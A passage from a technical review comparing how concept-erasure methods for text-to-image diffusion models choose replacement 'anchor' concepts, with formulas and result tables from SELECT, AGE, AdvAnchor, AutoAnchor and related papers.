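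Chatthee and colleagues report no alternative anchors other than those random classes, which they used to check that the ratio behaves well numerically. They didn't compare erasures of the same concept with different anchors.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, apply a similar rule to Flux, a flow-matching model. Such a model predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the latent should move from noise toward a picture. Their method leaves the weights alone and corrects the velocity during generation, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the correction out. At each step it computes

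Δv = v(anchor) − v(erased concept)

which points from the erased concept toward the anchor. It then measures how much of the velocity for the user's prompt lies along this direction. A strongly negative value means that the picture is heading toward the erased concept. If the value s falls below a threshold of −15, the method adds a correction of 3 × (−15 − s) along Δv. A value of −25, for example, gets a correction of 30 and becomes +5. Prompts above the threshold get no correction. The two extra predictions per step triple the time to generate an image, from about 5.5 to 16.4 seconds.

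The rule for choosing the anchor is to use the broader category if there is a clear one, and otherwise a similar but clearly distinct concept. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues first chose anchors by hand for 12 kinds of object, then had a language model, gpt-5.3-chat, choose them. They told the model to give the immediate parent category in one or two words, to avoid vague terms such as "thing", and to choose something that an image model can draw clearly.

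A classifier still recognized the erased object in 3.3 percent of images with the hand-picked anchors and 6.7 percent with the language model's anchors, down from 88.3 percent before erasure. Accuracy on the other objects was almost the same with the two kinds of anchor, at 86.3 and 85.9 percent. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues consider the two sets of results comparable and conclude that anchors can be chosen automatically.

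### When the category still contains the concept

Heng and Soh's theorem makes it possible to estimate how often "corgi" will still produce a corgi when the anchor is "dog". Suppose that a share w of the pictures a model draws for "dog" are corgis, and that these look like any other corgi pictures. If the surrogate for "corgi" is whatever the model draws for "dog", then

D_KL(p ‖ q) = log(1/w)

If 1 in 100 of the dogs a model draws is a corgi, redirecting "corgi" to "dog" makes any particular corgi picture 100 times less likely, but the prompt "corgi" still produces a corgi 1 percent of the time. If 1 in 3 is a corgi, the erasure mostly fails. Redirecting to a broader category therefore suits rare members of large categories, such as Grumpy Cat. It suits a MacBook less well if the model often draws MacBooks when asked for a laptop.

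Kumari and colleagues faced an extreme version of this problem with memorized images, which a model copies almost exactly from its training data. They redirected each memorized caption to looser descriptions of the same subject, but many of these descriptions still produced the memorized image. They kept the ten descriptions that produced it least often, added three of those that produced it most often to the prompts to be erased, and discarded training pictures that matched it. Across eight cases, the average share of near-copies fell from 60.1 to 0.3 percent.

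A developer could filter corgis out of the anchor images for "dog" in the same way. This should work best in Selective Amnesia and the noise-based version of Concept Ablation, where the pictures define the replacement. In the model-based version, the training goal is the network's prediction for "dog", which still allows for corgis. A developer could also deal with the overlap by adding a push away from the erased concept, as Chatthee and colleagues do.

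Results from Zhang, Zhong and colleagues are weak evidence that the overlap matters in practice. The language model and the human chose the same anchor for five of the 12 objects. For the other seven, the table shows in how many of 20 images the classifier still recognized the erased object.

| Erased object | Human's anchor | Still recognized | Language model's anchor | Still recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
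| Cassette player | electronic device | 0 | audio player | 1 |
| Chain saw | tool | 1 | power tool | 3 |
| French horn | instrument | 1 | brass instrument | 5 |
| Church | building | 0 | temple | 2 |
| English springer | dog | 0 | cat | 0 |
| Gas pump | pump | 2 | vending machine | 0 |
| Parachute | cloth | 0 | umbrella | 1 |

In the first three rows, the language model chose a narrower category than the human did, and the number of recognizable images rose from 2 to 9 out of 60. In the other four, it chose a different kind of thing, and the number rose only from 2 to 3 out of 80. This is consistent with the erased object making up a larger share of a narrower category, although the counts are small and French horns account for much of the difference. It also suggests a problem with asking for the immediate parent category, since the erased concept is most common there.

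Overlap can also harm the category itself. When Garg and Tiwari erased a trademark with "logo" as the anchor, CLIP scores fell for both the trademark and "logo". They suspect the model was learning to remove logos in general. Other members of the category are also at risk. Bui and colleagues found that redirecting to a closely related concept preserved other concepts better than redirecting to a broader category did.

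### Concepts with no useful parent

The rule is hardest to apply to concepts that are already broad. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues instruct the language model not to replace "dog" with "pet", because a picture of a pet is very likely to show a dog, and suggest "cat" instead. They also reject "building" as an anchor for "house" because the two are too similar, although their hand-picked list replaces "church" with "building". The choice of anchor may also matter more for broad concepts. In *SELECT*, Zhang and colleagues found that it affected the results of erasing "dog" more than those of erasing "corgi".

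Nudity poses the same problem, because the natural parent of "naked person" is "person", which includes naked people. Heng and Soh used "a person wearing clothes", which they call an antonym, and the two 2026 methods use "dressed person" and "dressed". These are sibling anchors rather than broader categories, since they keep the person but replace nudity with an attribute that excludes it.

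## The case for redirecting to a similar but distinct concept

Redirecting "corgi" to a sibling concept such as "dachshund" avoids the overlap between "corgi" and "dog", because no dachshund is a corgi. The user still gets something close to the request, a small dog with short legs, but without the pointed ears and fox-like face that make a corgi recognizable.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues treat siblings as a fallback, but *SELECT*, by Zhang and colleagues, makes them the first choice. It calls for an anchor close enough to the erased concept that the edit is small and disturbs little else, but without the concept's defining features, so that those features don't come back. For "corgi", an empty prompt is too distant and "dog" is too close. *SELECT* also calls for a separate anchor for each erased concept. Bui and colleagues had already argued that a fixed anchor, such as an empty prompt for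 everything, ignores how erasing one concept affects the others.

### What the anchor and the retain set each do

The formula behind SPEED, the closed-form method that Zhang and colleagues use in their main test, shows why distance should matter. For one erased concept c with anchor a, and ignoring a separate constraint that protects the empty prompt, Li and colleagues' solution simplifies to

W′x = Wx + [cᵀPx / (1 + cᵀPc)] · W(a − c)

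Here x is the embedding of any word, W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited one. P is a matrix that removes the part of an embedding shared with the retained concepts.

Every word that moves does so in the same direction, W(a − c), from the erased concept to the anchor. The fraction in front determines how far it moves. For "corgi", the fraction is usually close to 1, so the model treats the word almost as if it were the anchor. The fraction is zero for a retained concept and somewhere in between for other words, depending on how much they overlap with "corgi" once P has removed the retained part.

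Suppose the fraction for "poodle" is 0.2. The edit then adds a fifth of the difference between a corgi and the anchor to the model's representation of a poodle. That difference is much larger when the anchor is "ground" than when it is "dachshund", another small dog, and adding a fifth of it could seriously damage the model's images of poodles.

The anchor therefore sets the direction and size of the shift, while the retain set determines which words it affects. But if the retained breeds together account for nearly all of the corgi's embedding, cᵀPc approaches zero and the corgi barely shifts either.

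Closely related concepts still seem to be the right ones to protect, because erasure damages them most. Thakral (2025) plotted the accuracy of neighbor concepts against their CLIP similarity to the erased concept for several erasure methods. Most methods began to damage neighbors at a similarity of about 70 percent. ESD did serious damage at 78 percent, while Lyu and colleagues' adapter preserved neighbors up to about 90 percent.

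### How SELECT chooses

SELECT does all its work before the erasure. It produces an anchor and a list of concepts to retain, and passes both to an existing method such as SPEED or MACE. Zhang and colleagues define the candidates for an erased concept c as

SEC(c) = { a : parent(a) = parent(c), a ≠ c, Excl(a, c) = 1 }

SEC stands for "sibling exclusive concepts". A candidate must share the erased concept's parent category, and Excl(a, c) = 1 means the two are mutually exclusive in their core attributes.

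A language model generates the candidates. The prompt specifies concepts at the same level of detail as the erased one and excludes synonyms, broader categories, subtypes and concepts that differ only in minor ways, such as material or condition. For "cat", it gives the examples "dog", "raccoon" and "wolf". SELECT then applies two numerical tests to the candidates.

**Contextual activation** measures whether a candidate brings to mind the same things as the erased concept. The language model first lists words that people associate with the erased concept. BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words, then receives sentences with a blank, such as "A car is known for ___". The score compares how likely BERT is to fill the blank with an associated word w when the sentence is about the candidate and when it is about the erased concept:

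U(a) = P(w | sentence about a) / P(w | sentence about c)

SELECT gives priority to candidates with a low U because Zhang and colleagues found that the erased concept reappeared more often when U was high. The original 2025 version of the paper gives scores for two concepts.

| Erased concept | Candidates, from lowest U to highest |
|---|---|
| Car | train 0.27, bus 0.34, bicycle 0.56, motorcycle 0.89, truck 1.34 |
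| Blood | sap 0.67, red liquid 1.14, water 1.30, paint 1.77, juice 2.42 |

The scores for "car" seem sensible, since a truck looks more like a car than a train does. But for "blood", "red liquid" scores lower than "water", even though only red liquid could pass for blood in a picture. BERT learned from text alone, so U doesn't measure whether two things look alike. The associated words can also be vague, such as "size", "design" and "weight" for "car", which apply to almost any object.

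**Semantic coherence** measures whether a candidate fits into the prompts that people write for the erased concept. It uses perplexity, which is low for text that a language model rates as likely and high for text that it rates as unlikely. If p is the original prompt and p′ is the same prompt with the candidate in place of the erased concept, then

CoS(a) = PPL(p) / PPL(p′)

A higher score means a better fit. As a made-up example, suppose "a corgi on a beach" has a perplexity of 60. Replacing "corgi" with "dachshund" lowers the perplexity to 50, for a score of 1.2, while replacing it with "ground" raises the perplexity to 300, for a score of 0.2. Zhang and colleagues report that anchors with higher scores gave clearer pictures and left more of the background, layout and pose unchanged.

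The semantic coherence test favors words that are interchangeable with the erased concept, but the contextual activation test penalizes candidates that share too many of its associations. SELECT first uses U to filter out risky candidates, then picks the remaining candidate with the highest CoS.

### From corgi to dachshund

For "corgi", the 2025 version lists eight siblings: dachshund, poodle, beagle, basset hound, chihuahua, Shih Tzu, pug and French bulldog. Dachshund had a clearly higher coherence score than the others and became the anchor. Zhang and colleagues note that corgis and dachshunds have similar outlines and proportions, and that the images generated after erasure had none of the corgi's distinctive features.

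When erasing "corgi", SELECT adds the candidates it didn't choose as the anchor, such as poodle and beagle, to the retain set, on the assumption that the concepts most like a corgi are most at risk from its erasure. The anchor, dachshund, isn't in that set, so it gets no explicit protection. Xue and colleagues had already used a language model to choose similar concepts to preserve and related ones to erase, such as "Siamese cat" when erasing "cat". SELECT has no list of extra concepts to erase and relies on the anchor to deal with synonyms.

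In the 2025 tests, SELECT erased corgis more thoroughly than an empty-prompt or general anchor did, and it better preserved other dog breeds. The classifier still recognized a corgi in 0.1 percent of images with SELECT, compared with 31.7 percent with the empty-prompt anchor and 36.7 percent with the general anchor. It recognized other breeds in 77.3 percent of images with SELECT, 77.0 percent with the unedited model and about 74 to 75 percent with the other two anchors.

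### When is something a sibling?

The definition depends on a classification that nobody has written down, and the language model doesn't always follow it. The prompt in the 2025 version explicitly ruled out kinds of bird as siblings for "bird", but the published examples are penguin, pelican and flamingo. Bird was also SELECT's worst result among the ten concepts tested in that version. The classifier still recognized a bird in 21.7 percent of images, compared with about 5 percent or less for each of the other nine concepts. If the anchor was a penguin, the high rate is to be expected, because a penguin is a bird.

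Even the dachshund is a borderline case. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues compare five kinds of anchor and class dachshund as one that shares the corgi's looks rather than as an exclusive sibling.

The meaning of "sibling" also changes with the kind of concept. Under the revised prompt, a celebrity's sibling is another celebrity, preferably from the same profession, but not a relative or frequent collaborator. For nudity, it is a person in full working clothes, such as a gardener in overalls. For an artist's style, it is a style with clear visual contrast, and the prompt's examples for Van Gogh are photorealism and De Stijl, the Dutch movement known for grids and primary colors. These have little in common with Van Gogh's style, so the argument that a close anchor keeps the edit small applies well to dog breeds but much less here.

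### The nine-object test

In the main test in the revised version, from October 2026, Zhang and colleagues used SPEED to erase nine object concepts. They generated 200 images per condition and compared the average results for SELECT with those for two fixed anchors.

| Images recognized as the named concept | Empty prompt | General anchor | SELECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased concept | 45.9% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
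| Synonyms of the erased concept | 49.5% | 44.1% | 7.6% |
| Neighbor concepts | 91.4% | 91.6% | 92.5% |

SELECT's advantage is almost entirely in removal. It left the erased concept in about one image in 200, while the fixed anchors left it in a third to a half of images. It preserved neighboring concepts only about one point better. This is a little odd, because the main theoretical reason to choose a nearby anchor is that it should do less damage.

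Part of the explanation may be that a weak erasure usually does little harm to neighboring concepts. The fixed anchors often failed to remove the target concept, so their neighbor scores come from models whose handling of that concept had changed less. SELECT removed nearly everything it targeted and still preserved the neighbors slightly better. A fairer comparison would strengthen the other two erasures until they removed as much as SELECT did, then measure the neighbors.

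Averages can also hide severe damage from erasing a single concept. When Zhang and colleagues erased "dog" in the 2025 version, the general anchor left dogs in only 0.8 percent of images, but it lowered accuracy on the neighbors of "dog" from 99.5 to 44.4 percent. The empty prompt lowered that accuracy to 72.7 percent, and SELECT kept it at 99.4 percent.

Sibling concepts may also score better on removal when CLIP is the classifier. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the best match from a list of labels, so even a vague or garbled picture gets a label, which may be the erased concept. A clear picture of a dachshund is less likely to be misclassified this way.

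### How much of the gain comes from the anchor?

The nine-object test doesn't compare a sibling with a superclass, because the general anchor was "ground" for every concept.

The retain sets also differed. SELECT's contained neighbors of the erased concept, while those used with the two fixed anchors contained random concepts. For Spider-Man, the neighbors are Iron Man, Superman, Wonder Woman, the Flash and Aquaman, and the random concepts are banana, garbage truck, toothbrush, television and watermelon. SELECT therefore had two advantages, and the averages don't separate their effects.

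Upman (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, varied the kind of concepts in the retain set when erasing Bruce Lee. The choice affected both how well the erasure worked and how much pictures of Tom Cruise changed. The number of retained concepts mattered much less, and even two gave reasonable results. Upman recommends retaining concepts that share general features with the erased one but not its identity, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' reasoning about siblings.

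SPEED's formula gives some reason to think the anchor caused the improvement in removal. Retaining concepts related to the corgi shrinks cᵀPc, which should make the corgi harder to move, so SELECT's retain set should have hindered removal. But the formula describes a single embedding, and a real prompt has many, several of which carry information about the corgi. The neighbor scores are harder to interpret because the anchor and the retain set should both have improved them.

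The fixed anchors may also have done worse than they needed to. When Li and colleagues erased Snoopy with an empty-prompt anchor, they started with a retain set of 1,352 fictional characters, which SPEED then filtered. The CLIP score of images for "Snoopy" fell from 28.5 to 23.5, which they consider sufficient. Zhang and colleagues used five retained concepts per erasure and turned the filter off. They used the same settings for all three anchors, but a developer using an empty prompt with SPEED would probably choose a larger retain set.

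To separate the two effects, researchers could run the same erasures with every combination of anchor and retain set. Zhang and colleagues tried some of these combinations. They show sample images from erasures that use SELECT's anchor without its retain set. In the 2025 version, they also erased "banana" with and without the retained neighbors, and without them the model drew fruits such as mangoes and pineapples poorly. Their tests on 100 celebrities and 100 artists' styles separate the effects better because all the anchors share one retain list.

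In the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues also compare different anchors for "cat" and "Pikachu". The table gives CLIP scores for the erased concept, where a lower score suggests better removal.

| Kind of anchor | For "cat" | Score | For "Pikachu" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling | dog | 21.0 | Mario | 22.3 |
| Broader | pet | 28.6 | animated creature | 23.9 |
| Similar in looks | lynx | 27.6 | yellow plush | 27.1 |
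| Unrelated | sky | 28.1 | sky | 21.0 |
| Unrelated | car | 28.5 | car | 21.7 |
| Unrelated | ground | 27.8 | ground | 22.1 |

For "cat", the sibling is the only anchor that works. All the others score between 27.6 and 28.6, including the lynx, which is as close to a cat as a dachshund is to a corgi. For "Pikachu", all three unrelated anchors in the table score slightly better than Mario. Using a sibling can therefore determine whether erasure works for one concept but offer no advantage for another. These scores measure only removal, so they don't show whether redirecting Pikachu to "sky" harmed other cartoon characters.

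The choice of anchor had a much smaller effect with a different editing method. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* tests three anchors on five everyday classes, including cats and airplanes. The classifier still recognized the erased class in 7.4 percent of images with an empty prompt, 6.2 percent with a random concept and 4.6 percent with the paper's own choice of anchor. Accuracy on the other classes stayed between 97.9 and 98.7 percent. With the empty prompt, cats remained in 5.0 percent of images, compared with 26.7 percent in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 test. The two papers use different prompts and settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a better anchor has much less room to improve a method that already removes most cats with an empty prompt.

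## The case for letting an algorithm find the replacement

An anchor that works for one concept can fail for another. In Zhang and colleagues' nine-object test, the general anchor left pigs in 0.5 percent of images but cats in 92 percent. A developer with a long list of concepts to erase can't try several anchors for each one, so Bui and colleagues use an algorithm to search for suitable anchors.

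There are two other reasons to search. Many concepts combine several attributes, so the best anchor may have no name, and an algorithm can blend words or choose a point between them. The best anchor may also change during an erasure. Each update to the model's weights changes how much the erasure has damaged other concepts, so an anchor that was sensible at the start may be a poor choice several hundred updates later.

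### How Adaptive Guided Erasure searches

Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE) looks for an anchor that is closely related to the erased concept but isn't a synonym. For "garbage truck", "moving van" would qualify, but "waste collection vehicle" would not. Bui and colleagues drew these two requirements from their study of hand-picked anchors. On their website, they compare a model's concepts to points on a spiderweb. Redirecting one concept to another pulls two points together, which disturbs the rest of the web more if the points start far apart.

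AGE solves a minimax problem, in which one set of updates tries to lower a quantity and another tries to raise it:

min over θ′, max over a: ‖ε′(c) − ε(a)‖² + λ‖ε′(a) − ε(a)‖²

Here θ′ stands for the edited model's weights, c for the erased concept and a for the anchor. The erasing term, on the left, is the gap between the edited model's prediction for the erased concept and the original model's prediction for the anchor. The preserving term, on the right, is how much the edit changes the model's prediction for the anchor. Bui and colleagues set λ to 1.

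When AGE updates the weights, it makes both terms smaller. This is ordinary output matching, so "garbage truck" starts to produce moving vans and "moving van" continues to produce them.

When AGE updates the anchor, it increases both terms. Raising the erasing term should rule out synonyms, because the original model's predictions for "waste collection vehicle" and "garbage truck" are very similar. Raising the preserving term should keep the anchor close to the erased concept, because it favors concepts that the edit has changed a lot. Those are probably neighbors, since Bui and colleagues found that erasing a concept mostly damages its neighbors.

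*Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024), by the same group, had already used this kind of search. Its method looks for the concept that an erasure affects most, but only to protect it. AGE protects the concept it finds and also uses it as the anchor.

Words are discrete, so an algorithm can't move "moving van" slightly toward "ambulance". AGE instead gives each candidate word a weight and blends the words' embeddings in proportion. It can then adjust these weights gradually, as training adjusts a network's. An operation called Gumbel-Softmax turns the weights into shares that add up to 1. Its temperature setting controls how even the shares are, and at AGE's low setting of 0.1, one or a few words make up almost all of the blend. Standard Gumbel-Softmax also adds random noise each time it runs, so different words can dominate at different steps.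 To save computation, AGE considers only the 100 vocabulary entries whose text embeddings are most similar to that of the erased concept.

All candidates start with equal weights. At each step, AGE picks one of the concepts to be erased and retrieves the candidate weights it last used for that concept. It adjusts them once to raise the objective, stores them, and then adjusts the model once to lower the objective. In the main object experiments, five erased concepts share 1,000 steps, so each gets about 200.

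### Results on Imagenette

Bui and colleagues tested AGE on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognized classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The classes include church, French horn and tench (a freshwater fish). Each of four runs erased five classes at once and kept the other five, with 500 images per class. The results are percentages.

| Method | Erasing success (ESR-5) | Preserving success (PSR-5) |
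|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4 | 97.6 |
| ESD | 88.9 | 56.1 |
| UCE | 100 | 49.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 96.8 | 66.5 |
| MACE | 97.6 | 72.8 |
| Adversarial Preservation | 96.1 | 79.9 |
| AGE | 95.7 | 95.6 |

AGE left the retained classes almost unaffected and removed about as much as most other methods. UCE removed everything but ruined half the images for retained classes.

Most methods in the table differ from AGE in much more than the anchor. The comparison with Adversarial Preservation is the most informative, because that method also searches for sensitive concepts but redirects the erased concept to a fixed, generic anchor. AGE scores 15.7 points higher on preservation and only 0.4 points lower on removal. However, Imagenette's classes have little in common with one another, so the preservation score doesn't show whether AGE protects concepts closely related to the erased one.

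AGE's lead was smaller in other tests. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it scored 90.3 for removal and 83.4 for preservation, compared with 87.8 and 75.5 for ESD. Its preservation lead over ESD was about 8 points, down from nearly 40 on version 1.4.

For artists' styles, AGE was not clearly better than UCE overall. Its CLIP score was better for erased styles (22.4 against 24.5, where lower is better) but slightly worse for retained ones (30.5 against 30.9, where higher is better).

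For nudity, a detector set to a threshold of 0.5 found exposed body parts in 1.5 percent of AGE's images, 1.7 percent of Adversarial Preservation's and 2.4 percent of ESD's. At the more sensitive threshold of 0.3, Adversarial Preservation did better than AGE, at 3.6 percent compared with 5.1 percent. The anchors AGE used during this erasure included "model", "drawing" and "toy", which few developers would have chosen by hand.

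AGE also erased objects less thoroughly than ESD or Concept Ablation when prompts used another name for the object, such as "trash truck". Its ESR-5 fell to 62.3 percent on these prompts, compared with 81.6 for ESD and 67.4 for Concept Ablation. Zhang and colleagues generated their own sample images with AGE and one other self-contained method. Both visibly suppressed the erased concepts, but some images drifted in meaning or no longer showed a recognizable object.

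### Who writes the vocabulary

AGE can choose a replacement only from the candidate words it is given. Bui and colleagues tested four sources of candidates on Imagenette classes, measuring how well the method removed the target classes and preserved the others with each source.

| Source of candidates | ESR-5 | PSR-5 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 class names | 93.5 | 94.4 |
| The 3,000 most common English words, from Oxford | 87.7 | 85.4 |
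| CLIP's 49,408 tokens | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| 100 similar objects, listed by ChatGPT | 41.8 | 96.5 |

For the last row, the researchers asked ChatGPT for objects that resemble the erased one but are not the same thing. That request almost exactly matches AGE's own description of a good anchor, but removal mostly failed. In 58 percent of images, the erased class was still among the classifier's top five predictions. The search for a replacement for "church" had moved among "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". Raising the erasing term was supposed to rule out synonyms, but it can't when nearly every candidate is a synonym.

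When AGE searched ImageNet's class names, the anchors it selected started close to the erased concept and gradually became less related to it. Bui and colleagues attribute the stronger erasure to this change. If they are right, AGE worked best when it moved away from the close neighbors it was designed to find.

The formula helps explain why. Its erasing term never rewards a candidate for being close to the erased concept. At the first step, the edited model is identical to the original, so the preserving term is zero for every candidate and the search depends only on the erasing term, which is largest for the candidate least like the erased concept. Later, if "church" has begun to produce monasteries, for example, the erasing term is small for "monastery", so a different candidate can score higher.

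The protection against synonyms also weakens as the erasure succeeds, because the erasing term compares candidates with what the edited model draws for "church", not with what the original model drew. Once the model has stopped drawing churches, "chapel" can score highly on the erasing term. It can also score highly on the preserving term, since the edit has probably damaged the model's ability to draw chapels.

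The preserving term favors neighbors only indirectly, and it can also favor unrelated concepts that are easily damaged. Bui and colleagues found that images of two concepts, "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds a church's bells), got worse no matter which concept they erased. The original model already drew both poorly. The search could therefore favor "oboe" because the model draws oboes poorly, even if the erased concept has nothing to do with music. AGE keeps its anchors near the erased concept most directly by limiting the search to the 100 nearest words.

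ImageNet's class names may also have an unfair advantage in this test. They include all ten Imagenette classes, and the classifier that scores the images uses the same 1,000 labels. AGE protects whichever concept it uses as the anchor, so training can directly protect a retained test class that is among the candidates. Bui and colleagues chose this vocabulary as their default for objects after seeing how the four vocabularies performed on the same kind of test.

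The result with common English words better indicates what a developer could expect without such a well-matched list. With those words, AGE removed about as much as ESD (87.7 against 88.9 percent) and preserved far more (85.4 against 56.1 percent). AGE's near-perfect preservation depended on the well-matched list.

No vocabulary was best for everything. For artists' styles, Bui and colleagues preferred a list from ChatGPT, which preserved other styles slightly better than the Oxford words did. A developer who uses AGE no longer picks an anchor by hand but still has to pick a vocabulary, and a bad choice can undo the erasure.

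The experiments also give little support to the idea that the best anchor lies between words. When Bui and colleagues spread the blend over more words by raising the temperature, preservation got worse and removal showed no clear trend. Blends also didn't reliably produce intermediate pictures. The image changed gradually as more "church" was mixed into "English springer", a breed of dog, but with "Border collie" it switched abruptly from one breed to the other when the collie's share rose from 40 to 50 percent.

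A useful control would pick anchors at random from the same 100 words. If random anchors did as well as AGE's, the benefit would come from the word list rather than the search. This is plausible because the candidates start with equal weights and Gumbel-Softmax normally adds noise, so the earliest anchors may be close to random.

### AdvAnchor: disturbing the erased concept's own embedding

AdvAnchor, by Zhao and colleagues, creates an anchor without a vocabulary by adding a small learned vector to the embedding of the erased concept, such as "Van Gogh". From studying hand-picked anchors, they had concluded, much as Bui and colleagues did, that an anchor should stay close to the erased concept but lack its defining attributes.

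AdvAnchor calls the added vector a universal perturbation because it uses the same vector for every noisy picture. In a longer prompt, such as "a picture of a Van Gogh's painting", only the embedding of the artist's name changes, which should help preserve the rest of the request.

To find the vector, AdvAnchor compares the original model's predictions for the erased concept and for the anchor. It uses their cosine similarity, which is 0 when they are orthogonal, or at right angles. Zhao and colleagues tried two versions of the loss. One lowers the similarity of the whole predictions:

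cos(ε(a), ε(c))

The other lowers the similarity of what each prompt adds to the prediction for an empty prompt:

cos(ε(a) − ε(∅), ε(c) − ε(∅))

In both versions, the search stops when the similarity reaches zero. By default, AdvAnchor takes a noisy picture, adjusts the vector up to 30 times, and then updates the model's cross-attention layers once so that the erased concept produces the anchor's prediction. It repeats this cycle 50 times. A penalty discourages changes to the empty-prompt prediction throughout.

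The two losses set very different targets. For the same noisy picture, a model's predictions for any two prompts are usually similar, since both mostly describe the same noise. Making the whole predictions orthogonal would require an anchor for which the model barely removes noise, and the search seems to reach its limit on adjustments before that happens. When Zhao and colleagues erased nudity and raised that limit from 20 to 50, the number of exposed body parts detected fell from about 205 to 95, compared with 815 for the original model. With the other loss, the count stayed between about 199 and 238 because, they explain, that search quickly reaches its stopping point.

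The stopping rule also has an odd consequence. If the two differences from the empty prompt are orthogonal, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖ε(c) − ε(a)‖² = ‖ε(c) − ε(∅)‖² + ‖ε(a) − ε(∅)‖²

An anchor that satisfies the rule is therefore at least as far from the erased concept in the model's predictions as an empty prompt is, even if its embedding is close to the concept's. If AdvAnchor preserves other concepts well, the reason can't be that its anchors require a smaller change in the model's output than an empty prompt would.

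Zhao and colleagues also tested AdvAnchor and Concept Ablation in their experiment comparing SDD with ESD. The table again gives the average percentage of images that a classifier recognized as the named concept.

| | Erased style | Retained styles | Erased object | Retained objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.2 | 99.2 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 20.9 | 94.2 | 16.8 | 82.5 |
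| AdvAnchor, whole predictions | 4.2 | 94.1 | 3.1 | 85.7 |
| AdvAnchor, differences from the empty prompt | 10.2 | 95.8 | 18.3 | 82.9 |

With the whole-prediction loss, AdvAnchor removed far more of the target concept than Concept Ablation did, and it preserved other concepts about as well or better. With the difference loss, it did better than Concept Ablation on styles but about the same on objects.

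Van Gogh was an exception, because an empty prompt removed much more of his style than either of AdvAnchor's learned anchors did. The classifier still recognized the style in 12.4 percent of images after SDD, which uses the empty prompt, compared with 31.2 percent after AdvAnchor with the difference loss, 34.0 percent with the whole-prediction loss and 34.8 percent after Concept Ablation. SDD preserved the other styles slightly less well, at 95.8 percent, compared with 96.0 percent for the whole-prediction loss and 97.5 percent for the difference loss.

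AdvAnchor's largest advantage was on abstract concepts, which have no obvious neighbor. Zhao and colleagues erased six categories of unsafe content, including hate, violence and self-harm, and trained a classifier to recognize them. After erasure, the classifier assigned an average of 4.1 percent of AdvAnchor's images to the erased category, compared with 63.5 percent for Concept Ablation and 53.8 percent for ESD. AdvAnchor also preserved ordinary objects slightly better. This is good evidence for searching when nobody can name a suitable anchor. However, a low percentage means only that the images no longer look like the erased category, which would also be true of ruined images.

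The penalty on the empty-prompt prediction may matter as much as the anchor. *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) tested seven older methods with and without this penalty. Adding it to Concept Ablation lowered recognition of erased objects from 12.4 to 7.2 percent and raised recognition of retained objects from 75.7 to 82.9 percent. A hand-picked broader category can therefore come fairly close to AdvAnchor's results for objects if training also protects the empty prompt.

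AdvAnchor offers only a limited test of whether an anchor should keep changing during an erasure. In one variant, Zhao and colleagues finished the vector before they edited the model. After they erased nudity this way, the detector found about 103 exposed body parts, compared with 107 when they alternated between updating the vector and updating the model, so fixing the anchor in advance didn't make the erasure worse. But AdvAnchor's search uses only the original model, so its anchor never responds to the edit. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether it helps to use a search that does respond, as AGE's does.

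### What "adversarial" means here

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that causes a large change in a model's output. AdvAnchor uses one to build its anchor. The name doesn't mean that the edited model can resist an adversary, such as a user who searches for unusual prompts that bring the erased concept back. Zhao and colleagues' main tests use concept names and the I2P prompts, not prompts optimized to defeat the erasure. *CoreUnlearn*, a later method from the same group, has no special defense against such attacks either, and the paper acknowledges that it remains vulnerable.

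*AEGIS* (2026) does use an adversarial search to make erasure more robust. It repeatedly updates an embedding c* by

c* ← c* − β · sign(∇‖ε′(c*) − ε(c)‖²)

where β is the size of the step. Each update brings the edited model's prediction for c* closer to the original model's prediction for the erased concept. In other words, the search looks for inputs that still bring the concept back, as an attacker would, so that training can guard against them. AdvAnchor searches in the opposite direction, for an embedding that makes the original model stop drawing the concept.

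### Keeping a learned anchor at the right distance

A learned anchor can end up too close to the erased concept. *SuMa* (2025) takes its anchors from textual inversion, which learns an embedding for a made-up word from example pictures. The embedding becomes more specific as training continues, so *SuMa* uses one from an early step as the replacement and one from the final step as the concept to erase. But Chatthee and colleagues point out that the embedding can converge on the erased concept very quickly, which leaves little difference between the early and final embeddings and weakens the erasure. They prefer to let the user supply the anchor.

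*AutoAnchor* (Wen, Zeng and Ding, 2026) instead sets explicit limits on the distance. A language model writes sentences that contain the erased concept, and the method hides the concept and predicts the most likely word to fill each gap. It keeps the words predicted most often, groups them by their embeddings and discards any in the same group as the erased concept, which should remove synonyms. The average of the remaining embeddings is the starting anchor.

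AutoAnchor then adjusts this anchor so that its cross-attention maps match those of the erased concept. An attention map shows where a word affects the picture, so matching maps should give the replacement a similar layout. Because the erased concept would match perfectly, the search could return to it. To prevent this, AutoAnchor penalizes anchors that are closer to the erased concept than the nearest word-group center or farther from it than the farthest one. AutoAnchor sets both limits directly, whereas AGE relies on its maximization to keep the anchor close but distinct.

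Wen and colleagues tested the two stages separately by erasing Van Gogh's style with seven existing methods. Using the averaged words alone had almost no effect on removal on average, while the optimized anchor lowered the CLIP score for the erased style by about 6 percent. Concept Ablation benefited most. Its score for the erased style was 30.9 with its usual anchor, 31.3 with the averaged words and 25.0 with the optimized anchor. Its score for other concepts rose from 32.7 to 34.1 and then 35.0. These tests are better evidence for optimizing an anchor than AGE's experiments, because they change the anchor while keeping the erasure method the same.

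But the training procedure mattered too. With the same kind of optimized anchor, Wen and colleagues' own procedure brought the score for Van Gogh's style down to 19.0. Changing the procedure therefore lowered the score about as much as improving the anchor did. For nudity, the new anchor lowered Concept Ablation's score only from 33.3 to 32.1. Searching for the anchor added only 4 to 8 percent, on average, to the roughly 15 minutes that an erasure took.

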